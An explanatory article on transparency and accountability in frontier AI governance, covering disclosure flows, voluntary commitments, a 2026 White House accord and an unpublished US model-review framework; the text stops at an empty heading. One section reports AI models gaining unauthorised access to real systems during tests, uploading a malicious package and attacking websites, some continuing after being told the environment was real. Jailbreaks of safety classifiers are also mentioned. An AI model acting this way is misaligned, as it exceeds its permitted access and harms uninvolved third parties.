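# Transparency Requirements for Frontier AI Companies and Governments

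## Who holds information about frontier AI, and who is owed it

Transparency requirements for frontier AI specify what the companies that build the most capable AI systems, and the governments that deal with those companies, must reveal about what they know and do. A frontier model is an AI model that is among the most capable of its time. A frontier developer, also called a lab, is a company that trains such models; Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are the best known. Laws define these terms more narrowly, often by the amount of computation used in training. California's disclosure law, for instance, applies to companies whose models took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins (2025).

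Usually only the developer knows how much compute was used to train a model. In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish revealed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year fell below 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier, and that outsiders had generally guessed too high. Labs usually keep the figure secret for competitive reasons, according to IT之家's Chinese news report on the statement, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). So for most of the year, people outside the company could not tell which of its leading models a 10²⁶ threshold would cover.

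### What a released product does not reveal

Anyone can use a released model, and researchers can probe it with thousands of prompts, but they will learn little about how its developer made it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists what developers know and outsiders mostly do not: the training data, the safety problems that came up during development, and the results of internal tests. Suppose a model helps testers with a dangerous task in March, and the developer adds a filter before release in May. Outsiders can observe the filter in the released model, but not the March result or how many attempts the filter took. Security is just as hard to judge from outside, because a chatbot's answers don't show how well the company guards the model's weights, the file of numbers that a thief could copy and run.

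Outsiders cannot realistically learn what a frontier model can do by rebuilding it. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of a state-of-the-art model at hundreds of millions of dollars, and they add that the leading companies have stronger systems internally than the ones they sell. Outsiders can learn about a released product without its maker's cooperation, through user complaints, researchers' analyses, press coverage and competitors' scrutiny. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it, produces no such information. A regulator therefore cannot independently establish which internal systems exist, let alone what they can do. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear plants, where inspectors work on site with live monitoring data, and with drug trials, whose protocols companies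 must submit before testing starts. Anthropic acknowledges the lack of visibility in the summary of *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*: "Today, the world can't see what's going on inside AI labs."

Companies publish some information voluntarily. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers out of 100 on how much they disclose, and the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of that fall may be due to changes in the index, since the team rewrote many of its indicators and added companies such as Alibaba and xAI. But some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs, one of the higher scorers, disclosed its training computation in 2024 and withheld it in 2025. Companies disclosed least about training data, training computation, and the use and effects of models after release. Test results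 were easier to find, but companies often described their methods in too little detail for anyone to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its test questions overlapped with its training data, which matters because a model can score well by memorising the answers.

Bengio and colleagues accept intellectual property, competitive position and security as legitimate reasons for AI companies to withhold information, but note that withholding it can also hide the use of unlicensed data. Outsiders see the same lack of disclosure in either case.

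### Four flows of information

Companies and governments both hold power over frontier AI. Governments test, restrict, buy and use models, and as with companies, much of this happens out of public view. Information can move in four directions among companies, governments and the public.

**Company to government.** Companies can give officials material that would be dangerous to publish, and officials can act on it. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) give the example of a report on new biological or cyber capabilities, which national security experts could use to propose further tests or new controls. They call for the reports to go to an agency that can keep secrets, understand what it reads, act with legal authority and stay impartial, and they acknowledge that governments will have to build this capacity. Companies have also kept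 considerable discretion over their reporting. Google DeepMind's published framework states only that the company "aims" to inform authorities when a model crosses a dangerous threshold without adequate safeguards, and it lets the company decide what information to share. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the framework 50 percent for sharing test results.

**Company to public.** Publication lets outside experts look for mistakes in a company's testing, and lets customers, journalists and investors compare companies. It also creates a record against which others can assess the company's later claims and practices, according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026).

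**Government to public.** An agency can disclose which models it tested, the criteria it used to clear or block them, and what it bought and for which uses. Voters, legislators and courts need this information to judge whether officials used their powers well or favoured a particular company. In the United States, the main legal tool is the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request federal records and sue if an agency refuses. The federal government has not published its framework for reviewing new models.

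**Government to company.** Agencies can give companies test findings, warnings about attackers, and the standards they mean to apply. Charnock and colleagues describe how Anthropic and OpenAI gave non-public versions of their classifiers, the filters that detect harmful requests, to the UK's AI Security Institute and to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department unit that tests frontier models. Government testers found ways around the filters, including "universal jailbreaks", tricks that defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of request, and the companies used the findings to strengthen their defences. The testers could help only because the companies had first shared something the public could not have. Companies also need information about rules from agencies, since they cannot prepare for a standard they have not seen or contest a refusal that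 comes without reasons.

*What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) examines the commitments that companies made at the Seoul AI summit in 2024. Those commitments make publication the default, except for information that would increase risk, or would expose commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". Companies are to share that information with trusted actors, including their home governments. The weakness of this approach is that each company judges for itself whether an exception applies. Kolt and colleagues instead divide information by subject. Details of training and planned uses would go only to government, while information about risks, incidents and safeguards would also go to independent experts and other developers. A developer would receive its rivals' safety information only if it contributed its own.

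### Disclosure, verification and accountability

Disclosure means giving information to a named audience, such as the public, a regulator, an auditor or a legislature. Verification means that someone other than the discloser checks that the information is true and complete. Completeness is harder to check, because an auditor can confirm ten published test results without learning that an eleventh was left out.

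*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by the public administration scholar Mark Bovens, gives the standard account of accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The forum may be a person, such as a minister or journalist, or a body, such as a court, parliament or audit office. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The relation does not hold if the actor is free to give whatever account it likes or addresses nobody in particular. Bovens says transparency alone "is not enough", because it need not involve scrutiny by any specific forum. He does regard open government and freedom of information as prerequisites, since a forum needs information to know what to ask about.

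Scholars have disagreed over the last element. Some hold that reporting, justifying and debating already amount to accountability. Bovens sides with those who also require possible sanctions, because the possibility, even if never used, distinguishes being held to account from providing information without commitment. He then softens "sanctions" to "consequences" to include ombudsmen, who in many countries secure redress without the power to punish anyone. The forum also does not have to impose the consequences itself. An audit office, for example, can expose waste and leave parliament to act on it. An outside evaluator who may examine a lab but cannot fine it is in roughly the same position.

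*LAAF* (2026) applies Bovens's idea to software built on language models and adds the standards by which the forum judges. This addition matters for frontier AI because developers have written many of the standards themselves.

Two releases from 2025 show disclosure without accountability. Leading companies had promised the Biden White House that they would publish reports for all significant new public models. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro but published information on its safety tests only weeks later, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 with no system card. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* records a defence of Google's delay, that the promise never required the report to appear together with the model. The defence may well be correct, since the promise set no deadline. The promise was also informal, so no third party could enforce it, and nobody had the authority to settle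 what it meant. The delay drew criticism, and Bovens counts bad publicity as a possible consequence, so one could call this a weak form of accountability. But no forum could have demanded the test results on the day of release, when people were already using the model.

### The usual documents

A *safety framework* is a document a developer publishes to explain how it tests for severe risks and what it will do about them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reports in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that companies began publishing these frameworks in September 2023 and that sixteen agreed at the Seoul summit to publish one.

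A *system card* accompanies the release of a particular model and describes its tests, capabilities and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, for example, covers pre-release safety tests, tests of the models' coding and computer-use abilities, and an assessment of whether the models pursue aims their makers did not intend.

In a *risk report*, a company argues for a conclusion, so readers can challenge its reasoning as well as its data. In a 2025 pilot, Anthropic argued that its models from that summer posed no significant risk of sabotage, meaning autonomous actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe.

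An *incident report* is a notice to an authority or the public that an AI system caused or nearly caused serious harm. Kolt and colleagues want these reports to include near misses, and note that the existing public database, with more than 2,000 entries, covers only harms that occurred.

Companies usually write all four themselves. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) proposed making the safety framework and the system card compulsory for the largest developers, partly so that companies could not withdraw them later. Under that plan, a developer could redact sensitive passages and would certify its own compliance, but lying about compliance would be illegal. Because no one would routinely check compliance, much of the detection would depend on whistleblowers.

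### One incident along four routes

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic announced that some of its models, including an unreleased internal research model, had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library from which programmers download code, that Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs, and that the research model attacked third-party systems.

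A full report from company to government would state which model was involved, what permissions it had, how long the connection stayed open, which systems it reached and by what methods. The methods should go to the government rather than the public because criminals could copy them. A cybersecurity agency could then warn other owners of vulnerable systems. The same outside partner had built the evaluations in all four cases, so the agency could also trace the test environment and ask whether that partner worked for other labs.

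Among the public, the people whose systems the models attacked have the first claim to information. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) holds that being harmed by blameworthy conduct is almost always enough to make someone part of the "forum", the group with a right to demand explanations. These people depend on the developer for even the basic facts. A website's owner might notice an attack in the server logs but could hardly connect it with a model that nobody outside the lab knew about. Anthropic says it notified all the affected parties.

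Everyone else needs enough detail to judge the cause, and Anthropic's longer follow-up gave evidence that the faulty configuration was not the whole explanation. In a further experiment, staff edited a transcript to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation. Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, while acknowledging a greater possibility of real harm. The Next Web's explanation, that the environment had misled the model, was therefore incomplete. Anthropic released the edited transcript for others to study. It considered the behaviour misaligned but narrow in scope and unlikely in ordinary use. This is still the company's judgement of its own models, and Anthropic said it planned to work with METR on an independent review.

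An agency could tell the public when it learned of the incident, what it asked the company to do, and whether its own testers had examined the same model and missed the problem. Legislators could use that information to question the agency as well as the company. If the agency publishes nothing, legislators cannot tell whether it acted without announcing it or only filed the report.

Finally, government can send information back to the labs. Axios noted that OpenAI had also disclosed models reaching real systems during safety tests. An agency with detailed reports from both companies could warn a third developer which mistakes to look for, without exposing either company's secrets. It could also share its own analysis with Anthropic, or set conditions for resuming the tests.

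### Five questions for any arrangement

Five questions help to tell an arrangement that holds someone to account from one that only informs:

1. **What does the company or agency disclose?** A summary, the test results and the raw records support very different judgements.
2. **To whom?** A regulator may be able to order a change, while a researcher may be better able to spot the error.
3. **When?** Information that arrives before a release can alter the decision. Afterwards it can only help to repair or to assign blame.
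4. **Who checks it?** The checker needs enough access to notice what the discloser left out.
5. **With what consequence?** Someone must be able to act if the disclosure is false, late or missing, or if it reveals conduct that ought to stop.

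## The White House Accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on how companies should control and audit frontier models. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI firms should police themselves. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord created no new regulatory requirements.

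The accord is therefore an informal assurance between companies and officials, which no third party can enforce. But its text is public, because Trump posted one page of terms and one page of signatures on Truth Social, his social network.

In AI research, "superintelligence" usually means a system far more capable than people, but the accord's title uses the term more loosely. Trump had begun to call AI in general "super intelligence", and on the day of the signing he ordered the government to adopt the new term, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

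Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all recently disclosed tests in which their models reached systems outside the test environment. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as Washington's deliberately light response to such failures. According to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026), the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

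Some accounts call the accord the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The name appears in Londono's (2026) *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, and in Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Duball describes the same six signatories, White House meeting and four parts, so the two names almost certainly refer to one document.

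### The four layers

The signatories agreed that companies training and deploying frontier models should set up four layers of control and audit. Mascellino gives the fullest account of these layers.

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (how far it pursues the aims its makers intended) during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also ensure that their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
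2. An internal team checks that the controls work as intended and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the people who run the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

The accord's four layers resemble how large companies handle their finances. Managers run the controls, internal auditors test them, an outside firm audits the accounts, and a board committee oversees the process. But a company listed on an American stock exchange must also publish its accounts with the auditor's opinion, and regulators can punish both the company and the auditor. Under the accord, the reports go no further than the board committee.

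The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations.

### What would count as a breach

People can hold someone to a promise only if they can tell when it has been broken. For each layer, the table lists a fact that would show a breach and who would be in a position to see it.

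| Layer | Fact that would show a breach | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | The company trains a model without monitoring it for one of the named risks, or a model breaks into someone else's system | Staff; in a break-in, perhaps the system's owner |
| Internal checking team | The team does not exist, or managers leave a fault it reported unrepaired | Staff and managers |
| External auditor | The company appoints nobody, or denies the auditor the access it needs | The company and the auditor |
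| Board committee | The committee does not exist, includes executives, or ignores a report | Directors; for listed companies, shareholders can see who sits on it |

The clause on hacking is the one most likely to be broken in a way that an outsider could notice. It is also ambiguous, and nobody is responsible for deciding how to interpret it. The companies promised to "ensure" that models do not break into outside systems from test environments, as Claude models had before the accord. On a literal reading, a single new case would break that promise. On a looser reading, a company would still be in compliance if it had reasonable controls and repaired them afterwards.

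Failures in the internal layers can stay hidden for a long time. On the day of the signing, The New York Times, which had seen leaked company emails, reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. No internal team helped disclose this, and without the leak the public might never have learned of it.

The simplest way to breach the external audit provision would be to have no auditor. But unless the signatories set a deadline, a company without one can say it is still looking. A company could also hire an auditor and ask it only a narrow question, and outsiders would be unable to distinguish this from a broader audit.

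The board committee is easier to check, at least formally. Meta, Nvidia and Google's parent, Alphabet, are listed companies and name their board committee members in public filings. OpenAI, which has postponed its stock-market listing, is not required to. Membership lists also reveal little about how much power the members have. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes, so directors on an independent committee owe their seats to the executive whose decisions they oversee.

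Duball reports that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism for breaches. Trump listed the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could catch bad actors. He left out the Federal Trade Commission, which may be best placed to act on a broken promise because it can bring cases against companies that deceive their customers. If a company advertised an outside audit that it had never commissioned, the commission might have a case. Investors might have one too if the false statement appeared in the company's securities filings. Both routes would be hard to use against a company that says only that it has "robust internal controls", because they depend on a clear false statement.

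### The argument against relying on informal assurances

The general argument is that the public can rely on a safety promise only if its terms are clear, outsiders can check compliance, and the company faces consequences for a breach. The promise must also outlast the people and incentives that produced it, and the parties must be unable to weaken it among themselves. On this argument, the public should not rely on informal assurances because they lack these properties, but there are serious objections to each step.

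Some of the accord's terms are vague. A company could "monitor" a model by testing it once a year or once an hour, and an auditor could count as "independent" while depending on the company for most of its income. Defenders can reply that loose terms keep a promise useful in a field where the best tests change within months. This is a good reason to leave the choice of tests open, but not to be loose about procedure, because a company could publish the auditor's name, the date of the audit and a summary of the findings whatever tests the auditor used.

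The Next Web reported that six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the similarly loose Paris Call of 9 November 2026, which promises outside testing "where appropriate" but sets no deadlines or common risk limits. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) says that no state, company or international organisation can manage all these risks alone, yet the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

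One of the accord's four layers is an external auditor, so the complaint that nobody outside checks is partly wrong. However, the company chooses the auditor, and the findings stay inside the company. Confidentiality can help, since a company may show more to an auditor who will keep its secrets, and a confidential report can describe weaknesses that attackers could exploit if the report were public. Some labs have since let outside evaluators work inside the company with a right to publish, so not everything has to be confidential.

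A broken promise can damage a company's reputation and lead customers to leave, staff to resign and investors to sell, but only if people learn of it. Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public when it signed, had warned prospective investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Such a company has reasons to keep its safety promises even without fines. Most of the breaches in the table, though, would be visible only to insiders, so reputation can support disclosure rules but cannot easily replace them.

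The parties can also relax an informal promise together. The six companies will set the standards at their own meetings, and if all six find an audit too slow or too expensive, they can agree on a lighter one. A president who wants the industry to grow has little reason to object. Federal agencies can weaken rules too, but they normally have to publish the proposal, take public comment and defend the result in court if someone sues. Even an enforceable contract would not fully solve this problem, because the company and agency that signed it could amend it without asking anyone else.

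Defenders can point out that the same freedom made the accord possible. Six rivals agreed to it at one White House meeting, while Congress was at an impasse over AI legislation. Agreement among rivals also helps because a company that pays for careful audits alone may fall behind, and it can better afford them if its competitors pay too. But each company gets this benefit only if it can tell whether the others are complying.

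Promises can also lapse when people or incentives change. A new chief executive may not feel bound by a predecessor's signature, and a new president may not care about the accord. The best defence of an informal promise is that it is a first step towards law. Zuckerberg told reporters that the accord "isn't the only thing we will ever do", and Basu reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". But Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as an accomplishment in itself and said that the companies were "accepting responsibility". Duball calls the accord a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump continues to oppose. The accord could prepare the way for a law, or it could help delay one by letting officials say that the companies already have the problem under control.

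Commentators disagreed about the accord. Londono considers it in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, though one that leaves some questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the harm. Their disagreement is partly factual, and companies have made enough earlier promises to test it.

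### How companies kept their 2023 promises

In July 2023, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection made voluntary commitments to President Joe Biden's administration (Ee and O'Brien, *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*). Eight more companies, including Nvidia, joined that September (The White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Apple followed in 2024. Of the six companies that signed Trump's accord, only xAI had not made the earlier commitments.

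The companies made eight commitments. They promised to have insiders and outsiders attack their models to find dangerous behaviour, a practice known as red-teaming, and to share information about risks with one another and with governments. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights, let outsiders report vulnerabilities, help people recognise AI-generated material, and publish reports on their models. The last two commitments covered research on social risks, such as discrimination and threats to privacy, and the use of AI on problems such as climate change and cancer detection. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), the public reports were to include the results of adversarial testing.

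Lawyers and reporters saw the gaps immediately. The law firm Slaughter and May noted in *Biden makes new deal with leading AI companies* that the companies already tested their models before release, and that the commitment left open what the testing would involve and who would do it. O'Brien and Miller, reporting the announcement in 2023, observed that the terms did not specify who would do the auditing or hold the companies accountable.

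The White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) limited the commitments that mentioned particular models to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and gave GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of models then available. This vague wording mattered in 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card and told TechCrunch that it was not a frontier model. OpenAI was probably right if "current" means the frontier on the day of release, but if it means the frontier of July 2023, GPT-4.1 was probably covered, since it was more capable than GPT-4.

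*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman et al., 2025) turned the eight commitments into a detailed rubric and scored all 16 companies on their publicly disclosed behaviour. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was slightly above 50 percent. On protecting model weights, the average was 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

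The method counts only public evidence, so a company that guards its weights well but publishes nothing about it scores zero, the same as a company with poor security. Some of that silence may be sensible, because a detailed description of defences could help a thief. But a company could have disclosed that an outside firm had tested its defences without saying how they worked. Two years after the promise, outsiders still could not tell whether most signatories had kept it. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies proactively disclose how they meet their commitments, in a form that others can verify.

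The high scores give some support to informal promises. Several companies published reports and submitted models to outside testers though no law required it. After signing, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI also founded the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit for joint work on AI safety, according to *AI companies promised the White House to self regulate one year*. It is less clear how much of this the commitments caused. Slaughter and May had pointed out that the companies were already testing their models and publishing some information about them, and a company can score well for continuing to do so.

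The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* also presented the 2023 commitments as a step towards an executive order and bipartisan legislation. The order came in October 2023 and required developers of the largest models to report safety test results to the government. Trump revoked it about 15 months later, on his first day back in office in January 2025, and Congress has passed no comprehensive law on frontier AI. California, however, later required large developers to publish a safety framework.

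The commitments were written to stay in effect until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force, so they did not expire with Biden's presidency. But an informal promise can become doubtful without anyone formally withdrawing it. In March 2025, TechCrunch reported that Anthropic had removed several of the commitments from its website. Anthropic replied that it remained committed to them and would make this clearer on the site.

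### Reputation as a penalty

If secrecy reliably hurt a company's reputation, companies that published little would come under pressure to publish more. The Foundation Model Transparency Index allows a rough test because it ranks developers by name. Each edition uses 100 indicators, which record whether a developer discloses specific information about how it built its model, what the model can do, and how people use it after release. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell in 2025.

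The rise after the first edition suggests that public ranking can work, since some developers gave the researchers information they had not published before. The later fall is harder to interpret because the index itself changed, but those changes do not explain the gap between companies in the 2025 edition. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney both scored 14. IBM's result is evidence that a commercial developer can disclose nearly everything the index covers. However, IBM does not build the most capable models and may have less to lose from disclosure.

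The five members of the Frontier Model Forum that the index covered scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a low score but have little incentive to lead. If they are right, concern for reputation secures only a fairly low minimum of transparency. The index does not measure safety, and a developer that hides its training data may still test carefully for biological risks. But customers and investors can punish careless testing only if they find out about it, and they apparently tolerate a good deal of secrecy.

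### Anthropic's promise to pause

Publishing a report is much easier for a company than stopping work on its next model. Anthropic had made the harder kind of promise in 2023, in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy divided models into levels of dangerous capability and set out the safeguards each level required. If a model was about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training. The commitment was unilateral, so it held whatever other developers did.

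In February 2026, Anthropic published a third version of the policy and dropped that commitment. Its main reason was that if a careful developer paused while less careful competitors continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping would not have helped anyone. Anthropic also said that its tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that a single company could not achieve some of the strongest safeguards, particularly in security, without government help. It had hoped that its example would encourage binding rules, but the political climate had moved against them.

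The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises a public roadmap of safety goals and a risk report every three to six months. It may still delay development, but under narrower conditions. Its leaders would have to believe both that the company was ahead of its rivals and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

Chris Painter of the nonprofit evaluator METR, who had seen an early draft, welcomed the emphasis on public risk reports. But he told TIME that the change showed the company moving into "triage mode" because methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with capabilities. He also worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could grow gradually with no single point at which anyone had to raise the alarm.

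Anthropic may well be right that a pause by one company would achieve little if its rivals overtook it, and it announced the change openly and gave its reasons. But rivals were already racing when it made the pledge in 2023, and a pledge to stop unilaterally is valuable only if the company keeps it when stopping would hurt its business. Anthropic could withdraw the pledge without the agreement of anyone outside the company. People who had relied on it, including employees who joined because of it and officials who thought it made regulation less urgent, had no say.

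The White House Accord partly addresses Anthropic's complaint, because six companies made the same promises at the same time. They promised controls and audits but did not agree on when to stop training a model. The companies also cannot easily check on one another. If xAI's auditor finds that the company's controls have failed, the report goes to xAI's board, and Anthropic has no more right to see it than the public does.

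## The unpublished US framework for reviewing new models

In the summer of 2026, the US government completed a framework for reviewing frontier models before their release, showed it to selected companies and refused to show it to anyone else. The White House Accord, by contrast, is public but unenforceable. Companies have good reason to follow the review framework, because the administration had just forced one developer to withdraw its two most advanced models.

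Trump revoked Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) without replacing its rule on reporting safety tests to the government. His administration changed course after models became able to find and exploit serious software flaws on their own. An analysis on the legal site Mondaq attributes the change to Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber.

### What the order set up

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to set up a review, in consultation with White House offices and the Commerce Department. The review has four steps.

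1. The agencies develop classified benchmarks, or tests, of models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director designates the models.
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
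4. The developer and the government together select those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The order covers models based only on their hacking ability, so a model that gave dangerous help with biology but was mediocre at hacking would not be covered. The 30 days cover only the time before the trusted partners receive the model, so ordinary customers may wait longer. An unsigned draft had set the review period at 90 days, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

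The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A developer could therefore release a model without submitting it for review and not violate the order. But the disclaimer applies only to that section, and officials keep any powers they have under other laws, including export controls. The order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so a company whose review took 50 days could not sue to enforce the 30-day limit.

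The order calls only the benchmarking "classified", which leaves open whether the rest of the framework should be public. The classified benchmarks alone make the American system unusually hard for outsiders to follow. *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, contrasts them with the European Union's AI Act, whose criteria for classifying systems are public.

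### The restrictions of June 2026

Until then, CAISI had been the main federal tester of frontier models. NIST, the standards institute that houses it, had announced agreements for CAISI to test developers' models before release, and the commerce secretary had made CAISI the industry's main point of contact in government.

A week after Trump signed the order, The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays the Journal's account. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was one of the officials who gave the instruction, amid concern that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI was to keep testing and sharing results inside the government. Some officials complained that the order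 assigned CAISI's existing work to a new group.

CAISI still published some work on models from Chinese companies. On 17 July, NIST (2026) released CAISI's detailed *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI also worked with its British counterpart on the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), and NIST later listed a publication on GLM-5.3.

The GLM-5.2 report does include American models, for comparison. One test measures how far a model can get in turning a known flaw in a web browser's code into a working attack. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 57 percent, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 41 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent. So officials evidently did not think every cyber score was too dangerous to publish, even for a leading American model. But those models were already known, and readers cannot learn from the scores how a new American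 model fares in review or what the government then decides.

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security used export controls against Anthropic. It gave the company 90 minutes to comply with a directive that led to the worldwide suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The government had never used this legal authority to control access to a model, according to the *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), which the nonprofit Protect Democracy filed in its later lawsuit to obtain the framework.

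The two sides disagreed about the reason, which involved a jailbreak. Anthropic said the government had overstated how serious it was, while Trump's adviser David Sacks blamed the company for declining to "fix" the problem on the government's terms, as SecureWorld's *Alert* recounts. An effective jailbreak of a model this good at hacking could justify very fast action, but outsiders had only the conflicting accounts of two interested parties.

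On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to about 100 vetted American organisations, including infrastructure operators, federal agencies and cyber defence firms. The bureau lifted the controls on 30 June, and both models were fully available again on 1 July. The government did not publish the names of the first organisations to regain access or the criteria for choosing them.

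While those controls were still in force, the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved users, according to Semafor. OpenAI agreed. Protect Democracy notes that the government issued no public order. OpenAI may have thought the request sensible, but it had a strong reason to agree regardless, because a competitor had just lost its best products at 90 minutes' notice. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system.

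### What leaked about the framework

The agencies finished the seven-page framework, dated 31 July 2026, just before their deadline. On 3 August, an unnamed White House official confirmed to Axios that it was complete but would not reveal its contents. The official said that documents being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

The next day, White House staff went over the framework with companies they had invited. Nvidia employees took part, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*. Companies that were not invited learned nothing about the framework's contents. It was unclear whether any foreign government could become a trusted partner. The European Union declined to comment, and Britain did not reply to Axios.

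People briefed on the meetings described some of the terms to reporters. Axios' *Scoop* gives the fullest account:

- A covered model is a closed one, meaning that its developer does not release the weights. It must also have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a national security risk. The framework clearly defines neither condition.
- Open models, whose weights anyone can download, are exempt. The framework explicitly leaves them unrestricted after release.
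- During the 30-day review, the developer must limit its own employees' access to the model, keep it in a high-security environment and log who uses it.
- Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review, and no single office is in charge.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible, so that testers would examine nearly the same system that customers will use. But by then a developer may have been using the model internally for months. It has usually planned the launch too, which makes a serious objection harder to accept.

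The undefined terms matter more because several offices share the review. "State of the art" could mean the best model in the world or any of the top ten. A developer whose model ranks sixth would need to know which meaning applies before it could plan a release. If officials have settled on a meaning in their meetings, only the companies that attended know it.

The exemption for open models is the most surprising of the leaked terms. A developer can withdraw a closed model, as Anthropic did in June, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. CAISI warns that users who run an open model themselves can remove its safeguards, and it rated GLM-5.2's hacking ability as similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, a leading closed model released in February. Review before release would therefore be more useful for open models than for closed ones. Officials may have had good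 reasons for the exemption, since an American rule would not bind Chinese developers and could leave American open models further behind Chinese ones. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, an advocate of open models, had met Trump and Lutnick the week before the briefing. Without the government's reasoning, outsiders can't tell whether his views affected the decision.

### The lawsuit over the records

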